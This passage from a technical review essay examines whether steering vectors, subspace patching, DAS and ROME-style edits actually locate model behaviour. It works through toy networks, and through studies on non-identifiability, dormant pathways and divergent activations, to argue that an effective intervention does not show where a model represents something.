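Early removal eliminated the task-specific effect in all 14 cases tested, seven in each model. Much of the effect survived only when removal was delayed until blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. Comparison directions began to affect the answer at earlier blocks, so the part that survives late removal isn't necessarily specific to the task.

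Early cancellation therefore shows that the first several blocks don't turn the vector into something that can replace it, but the vector could still act as a state. The register edit would probably fail the same test, even though the move-swap and conflicting-continuation tests indicate that the model computes from the register's edited value. In Q8, the most important edge reads the edited token at layer 22, so if an experimenter made the edit at layer 12 and reversed it at layer 15, little would be left to read. The experiment mainly measures how long later layers still depend on the vector.

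Subtraction can also remove too much. If the intervening blocks have offset half of the vector, subtracting all of it leaves a vector half as long pointing in the opposite direction. This could cancel a real contribution from the rest of R(m).

A third run would help to interpret the result. The table shows how the shift at block m differs between the runs.

| Run | Shift at block m |
|---|---|
| Add the vector early and leave it in | αs + R(m) |
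| Add it early and subtract it at block m | R(m) |
| Add it only at block m | αs |

The third run is one point on an ordinary injection-layer curve. If αs has the full effect by itself, the later blocks can work from the original vector without the earlier blocks' responses. If neither part works without the other, the later blocks need both the vector and those responses.

The vector needs some later processing to have its effect. When Shih and colleagues added it only after the last block, its effect was near zero in both models (−0.032 in Qwen and 0.057 in Llama), so it doesn't work by raising the answer's logit directly. Todd and colleagues similarly found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers. The vector therefore has to enter early enough, and stay long enough, for the middle and later layers to use it.

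### Changing which label is correct

Another possibility is that a steering vector carries a general signal for "the correct answer". To test this, Shih and colleagues had the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels and switched which label stood for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the change that steering causes in the score of label 0 minus label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

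effect that follows the correct answer = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

effect that stays with the label = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

If steering always raised the correct label by 1, g₀ would be 1 and g₁ would be −1, giving effects of 1 and 0. If it always raised label 0 by 1, the effects would be 0 and 1.

The part that followed the correct answer was slightly negative, −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama. The part that stayed with the label was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%, so at least Qwen could clearly use the format.

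This rules out a general correct-answer signal, but not a task state. A vector that makes a model translate into Spanish should make it write a Spanish word, but there is no reason it should help the model pick label 0 or label 1, and it could well interfere with that choice.

Relabelling is more informative when the steering vector comes from multiple-choice prompts. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means vectors from questions about social norms, where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. Once A stands for "expected", a vector built to favour "expected" should favour A if it works through meaning, but still favour C if it works through the letters.

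Averaged over four models, the effect of steering depended more on the answer letter than on its meaning. With the original assignment, steering raised the intended answer's log-probability relative to the contrasting answer's by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, it still favoured the original letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while its effect on the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A part of each vector with 15% of its squared length alone produced 96% of the letter effect, but removing that part did not make the effect of the rest match the meaning any better. The same problem could affect Ismail and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which also relied on answer letters.

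The result didn't hold in every test. When Gao and colleagues also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letters. The vectors also followed the meaning on a second dataset about social behaviour, SC101. That experiment used middle layers, while the one on the first dataset used later layers, so depth could explain part of the apparent difference between tasks. In a sweep over depth on the first dataset, vectors followed the letters more than the meaning from about 60% of the way through the models onwards, but not at the halfway point.

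A vector that follows the meaning through every relabelling may still only favour one answer, whatever symbol stands for it, so it hasn't passed the test that the register passed. To show that the vector sets a state, an experimenter would have to change what the model does next with that answer and check that the result changes accordingly.

### Looking in more than one place

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their transplant tests one token, at one block, for one task in each model. The task could be spread over several positions, as some tasks probably are. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that copying the last token's activation worked well for a task that relied on stored knowledge but poorly for one that required sorting items into categories. For the categorisation task, the paper locates the rule at the answer tokens of the individual examples,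 so a transplant at the last token alone would miss it, even at the best layer.

The most useful next experiment would therefore repeat the transplant at every block, first at the last token and then at the examples' answer tokens as well. If the past-tense task reaches Qwen's last token in blocks 16 to 18, the effect of the last-token transplant should rise sharply there. The researchers could then add a steering vector at those blocks and compare it with a natural change that restores the task. If the vector worked at a similar length and in a similar direction, that would be good evidence that steering recreates the natural state there. If it still had to be much longer than the natural change, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that steering works differently from the model's own processing.

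## Why an effective intervention does not locate a behaviour

Suppose that adding a vector at layer 16 reliably makes a model more polite. This doesn't show that the vector is the model's own direction for politeness, or that layer 16 is where the model represents it. Many other vectors might have worked just as well, and the model might not use that direction or that layer when nobody intervenes. The steered activation might even be one that no prompt would produce.

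### Many vectors, one output

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation at the injection layer. Adding a steering vector s at a small dose α changes the logits by about αJs. If a direction n lies in the null space of J (Jn = 0), adding any multiple of n to s leaves the predicted logits unchanged.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and the later layers respond only to their sum. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (−3, 5) raises the sum by 2, so all three have the same effect on the output. They differ by multiples of (1, −1), the null direction here. The vector (0, 2) is orthogonal to (2, 0), and (−3, 5) has a cosine of −0.51 with (2, 0), but measuring the output could not show which of the three the model normally uses.

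Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to conclude that behaviour alone can't single out one steering vector. They tested it at the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using difference-in-means vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment. They scored the steered answers with existing classifiers.

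The first experiment added a random vector of length one, orthogonal to the steering vector, and compared the trait scores with those from the steering vector alone. The average Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible.

The second experiment compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. The two vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, so Venkatesh and Kurapath judged them equivalent.

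### How strong is the evidence for equivalence?

The proof is local and linear, and it works only if J has a null space. In the residual stream, an exact null space is probably tiny, because the unembedding matrix has far more rows than columns and each layer's Jacobian, the identity plus the layer's response, is usually invertible. For a vector added at the last token, the only step that necessarily discards anything is the final normalisation, which removes changes in the stream's length. That leaves one null direction per prompt, generally a different one for each. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8 and found no direction that every later component ignores.

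A large approximate null space, in which the output responds only weakly to each direction, is much more plausible. But Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate that it takes up 86% to 94% of the space doesn't establish that it exists. They counted the directions in which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts, and later layers may still respond strongly to those directions. The count also depends on the sample size. If each prompt supplies one activation, the covariance matrix has rank 199 at most, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would appear empty however the later layers responded to them.

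A random orthogonal vector needn't lie in the null space either, and another of their measurements suggests that these vectors didn't. This time they added an orthogonal vector of the same length as the steering vector and measured how far the logits moved. The logits moved 85% to 105% as far as they had with the steering vector in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. A vector in the null space would hardly have moved them.

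Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length moved the logits even more than adding an orthogonal vector did. In Qwen, the addition had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of the replacement. A model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71, because adding an orthogonal vector of length L moves the activation by L, while swapping one vector of length L for an unrelated one moves it by √2 × L. Llama's ratios were somewhat lower, at 0.47 to 0.68.

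The trait scores did stay close in the first experiment, but the vector added there had length one, and the paper doesn't report the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector has length 10, adding an orthogonal vector of length one turns it by only 5.7°. We would expect such a small change to make little difference.

Two vectors can also look equivalent because both have weak effects. If each raised sentiment by a tenth of a standard deviation, their scores would match whatever their directions. The unsteered scores appear only as the zero point of the dose curves, and the paper gives no effect size for steering. This matters most for the pair with a cosine of −0.54. A principal component has no preferred sign, so we could reverse this one and make the cosine +0.54. Its effect on sentiment, if it has one, should then roughly reverse too, so the reversed component would point closer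 to the steering vector but steer sentiment the wrong way. That is possible, but the matching scores would also be unsurprising if neither vector changed sentiment much.

Some comparisons were not close. In a test of different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the ordinary prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifier scores, but d is divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance makes it smaller for the same difference in means.

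Different vectors can produce similar trait scores, so a good score doesn't show that a vector is the direction the model itself uses. The experiments don't show that most directions are interchangeable, or that vectors with similar scores produce the same full output.

Two steering vectors can have the same effect on the output but different footprints. In the two-coordinate example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) differ from the injection layer onwards. Suppose one attention head reads the first coordinate and another reads the second. Blocking the first head would stop (2, 0) from working but leave (0, 2) unaffected. An experimenter could then block the same head in the unsteered model and give it a prompt that calls for the behaviour. If the behaviour still occurred, (2, 0) would be a poor candidate for the signal the model normally uses to produce it.

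This narrows the candidates but may leave more than one. The natural signal could use both heads, or a backup could take over from the blocked one. Dissimilar vectors can also produce similar patterns of effects across components, as the three refusal vectors in Gemma did.

### A successful patch through a dormant direction

Subspace patching is meant to be more precise than copying a whole activation. It copies only the component along one or a few directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Changing the output as intended does not prove that the model stores the relevant information in those directions, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a small counterexample.

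Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 2 × (second value) + (third value)

The output always equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second affects the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy in parts of the hidden activation from a run on x = 5.

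| Part copied from the x = 5 run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch sets the average of the first two values to what it was in the other run, raising it from 0.5 to 2.5 by adding 2 to both values. The first value supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns it into a change in output. Patching either value alone doesn't change the output. Patching their average produces the right answer through a pathway that is dormant in every normal run, while the third value, which normally determines the output, stays at 1.

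Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, using the same Mary-and-John task as the study of backup heads. They looked for the direction that represents which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP at layer 8, so they trained one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after that layer.

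The table gives the average reduction in the correct name's lead over the other name. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they copied | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part of the hidden activation that the output matrix maps to zero. That matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the part that does not affect the queries of three important later heads.

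If the model uses a direction, removing the direction's disconnected part should not change the patch's effect. In the MLP, removing it eliminated most of the effect, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, patching worked with the full direction, with the direction minus its disconnected part, and with the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that the MLP learned this function in training.

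### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion can rule out a good direction.

They use the toy network to show this. The direction of the third value, (0, 0, 1), carries the input. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along this part gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the proposed test makes the good direction look illusory.

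The result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Subspace patching normally scales a direction to length one first, which would make the output 5 here. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling would make the good direction look even worse, but in this example it makes the direction look better.

This doesn't fix the test, because the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0), also gives 5 after scaling. Without scaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's 1.8. The toy network has a single output, so the connected parts of all directions differ only in length, and the test can't distinguish them. A real MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this problem, but the toy network shows why the test needs support from other evidence.

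Wu and colleagues also object to how success was measured. The MLP patch reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so halving the lead is a large effect for one of them. The average lead is about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large change but still favours the correct name, so the answer rarely changes.

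In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on one pair may overfit that pair. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used different names, objects and templates.

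The deeper dispute is about what counts as a part of the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the illusory direction play the role of the faithful one, so calling it illusory assumes that the original units are the right ones. They defend this assumption for real models by arguing that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

The two groups mostly agree on the practical question. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the intended answer about 70% of the time, while the best direction in the MLP did so about 4% of the time. Neither result suggests that the MLP holds the order of the names. Whatever we call the MLP direction, changing the output through it is not enough to show that the model uses it.

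### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the MLP, the learned direction did more than the whole activation that contained it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen more generally. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in two runs, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. To first order, copying the whole activation changes the score by w · Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length one changes it by

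(d · Δ)(d · w)

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others opposes it.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole activation changes the score by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and the remaining direction contributes −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect because the output doesn't respond to the natural change. Copying the component along the halfway direction still changes the score by 0.5, which is a two-dimensional example of the dormant pathway.

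DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer, so it favours directions with a larger effect than copying the whole activation from the other run. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 90 tasks in models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole activation just before the output exactly reproduces the other run's answer, but the learned direction had a larger effect there on almost all tasks. For a movie-review question in Qwen2.5-0.5B, its effect was three times as large. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess, which is good evidence that the excess came from the objective rather than from the network.

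The same reasoning applies to steering vectors. To first order, adding αs changes the score by αw · s. If training rewards only this change and fixes the vector's length, the best vector points along w, the direction to which the output is most sensitive, regardless of Δ. A difference-in-means vector instead points along the average Δ, so it reflects what varies between the prompts. In the second example, the two vectors would be orthogonal. If the model uses a direction, activations should vary along it between the prompts and the output should be sensitive to it, but a large steering effect establishes only the sensitivity.

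### Editing facts in the wrong place

An edit to one layer can change a model's answer even when the fact appears to be stored in another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared Causal Tracing with two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. Causal Tracing is a form of activation patching that estimates which layers store a fact, such as the location of a landmark. ROME and MEMIT change the weights of selected MLPs so that the model gives a new answer. They worked well in early and middle layers, even though Causal Tracing often located the facts in other layers.

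The paper found that edit success was "essentially unrelated" to the tracing results. If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, the layers with the strongest tracing results should also have been the best ones to edit. The finding held for other ways of locating facts, other editing methods and measures of success, and several models and datasets.

ROME's formula makes the result less surprising. It replaces an MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For a hidden activation x, the MLP's output changes by

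(b · x) a

ROME chooses b so that b · x is large when the text mentions the chosen subject, and a so that the later layers produce the new answer. In effect, it adds a steering vector that is active for one subject. This can work even if W never stored the old fact, as long as the layer receives enough information to recognise the subject and later layers can use a.

Makelov and colleagues connected this to dormant pathways. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found subspace interventions that closely approximated ROME's edits. When they removed the part of each direction that the output matrix ignores, the edits lost almost all their effect. That part had served to recognise the subject, while the rest produced the new answer. Such an edit is fine for someone who only wants to change a fact, but its success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

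*Does Localization Inform Editing?* still regards Causal Tracing as a reasonable way to locate information. A method can find where a model stores a fact without finding where to change it. But there is no independent record of where the facts are stored, and the different tracing methods could share a bias. The absence of a correlation shows that tracing was a poor guide to editing, but it does not confirm that tracing found the right layers.

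These experiments changed weights in older models, so they don't directly establish how well localisation predicts steering. Some recent steering results are consistent with them. Sinii and colleagues found that the effect of steering varied little across layers, which leaves little for a localisation method to predict. Wang, Dang and colleagues found that steering had no measurable effect at the layer where they could best detect emotion.

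Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned patches more directly, mapping effects across layers and parts of the sentence in six models with up to a billion parameters. At some sites, copying the whole activation from the other run had no significant effect, but a learned direction changed the answer. A map of learned effects would mark these sites as carrying the information. Most of the additional effect came through later attention weights, which played only a small part in refusal steering. The learned directions seem to redirect attention to sites the model would otherwise have ignored.

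Conversely, a component may contribute to a behaviour in every normal run and still be a poor place to control it, because other components compensate when an experimenter changes it.

### Activations the model never produces

Even an intervention in the right direction, at a layer the model uses, can create an activation unlike any that occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They examined examples of three common methods: patching with a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than one would expect from the variation among natural activations.

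Combining parts of two natural activations can produce an activation outside the natural range. Suppose natural activations with two coordinates fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

Divergence from natural activations is often harmless. If the later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, changing it from 2 to 20 may produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the rest of the computation will be the same. Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim. The change wouldn't affect a claim that the sign controls the answer, but it would make the experiment useless for estimating how large the value normally is.

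The harmful cases are those in which the unusual activation recruits a pathway that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues show that even a difference-in-means vector can do this. Their small network has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural examples, and the mean of A's examples minus the mean of B's is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

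| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second example | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, first example | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second example | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

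Adding the vector moves both B examples into class A. It moves the first entirely through unit 3, which no natural example activates. Someone who measured only the output would conclude that the vector had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A.

Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the vector works only by activating this hidden pathway holds for the first example but not the second, which changes class through unit 1, a unit the network also uses for a natural A. The same vector can therefore act through a dormant pathway on one input and an ordinary one on another, and averaging over inputs would hide this difference.

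As a check, Grant and colleagues project the steered activation onto the nearest point between the natural A examples. The effect then disappears, and they take this as confirmation that it came from the divergence. But both steered examples project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so the projection also removes the effect that ran through unit 1. The midpoint of the two natural A examples isn't in class A, so moving an activation closer to natural ones doesn't necessarily make it natural.

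Recruiting a dormant unit can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With natural activations, that signal has to exceed at least 1.25 before the network chooses C. After the vector activates unit 3, a signal above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with weak signals would see the intended change to A but miss the lower threshold for C.

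Training interventions to stay closer to natural activations may help. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for divergence when training DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. A small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In synthetic tasks, directions trained with a related penalty also transferred better to classes outside the training set. As they acknowledge, less divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway, because even a small divergence can activate one.

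The size of the departure is therefore only a warning sign for steering. The function vector that was 77 times as long as the natural change almost certainly produced divergent activations, but its length doesn't show which pathways it used. A more direct test is to record the range of each later unit's activity when prompts naturally call for the behaviour, then steer the model while holding every unit within its range. In the small network, this would keep unit 3 at zero. The vector would then fail on the first B example but still work on the second, so the test would distinguish the two cases that the projection merged.
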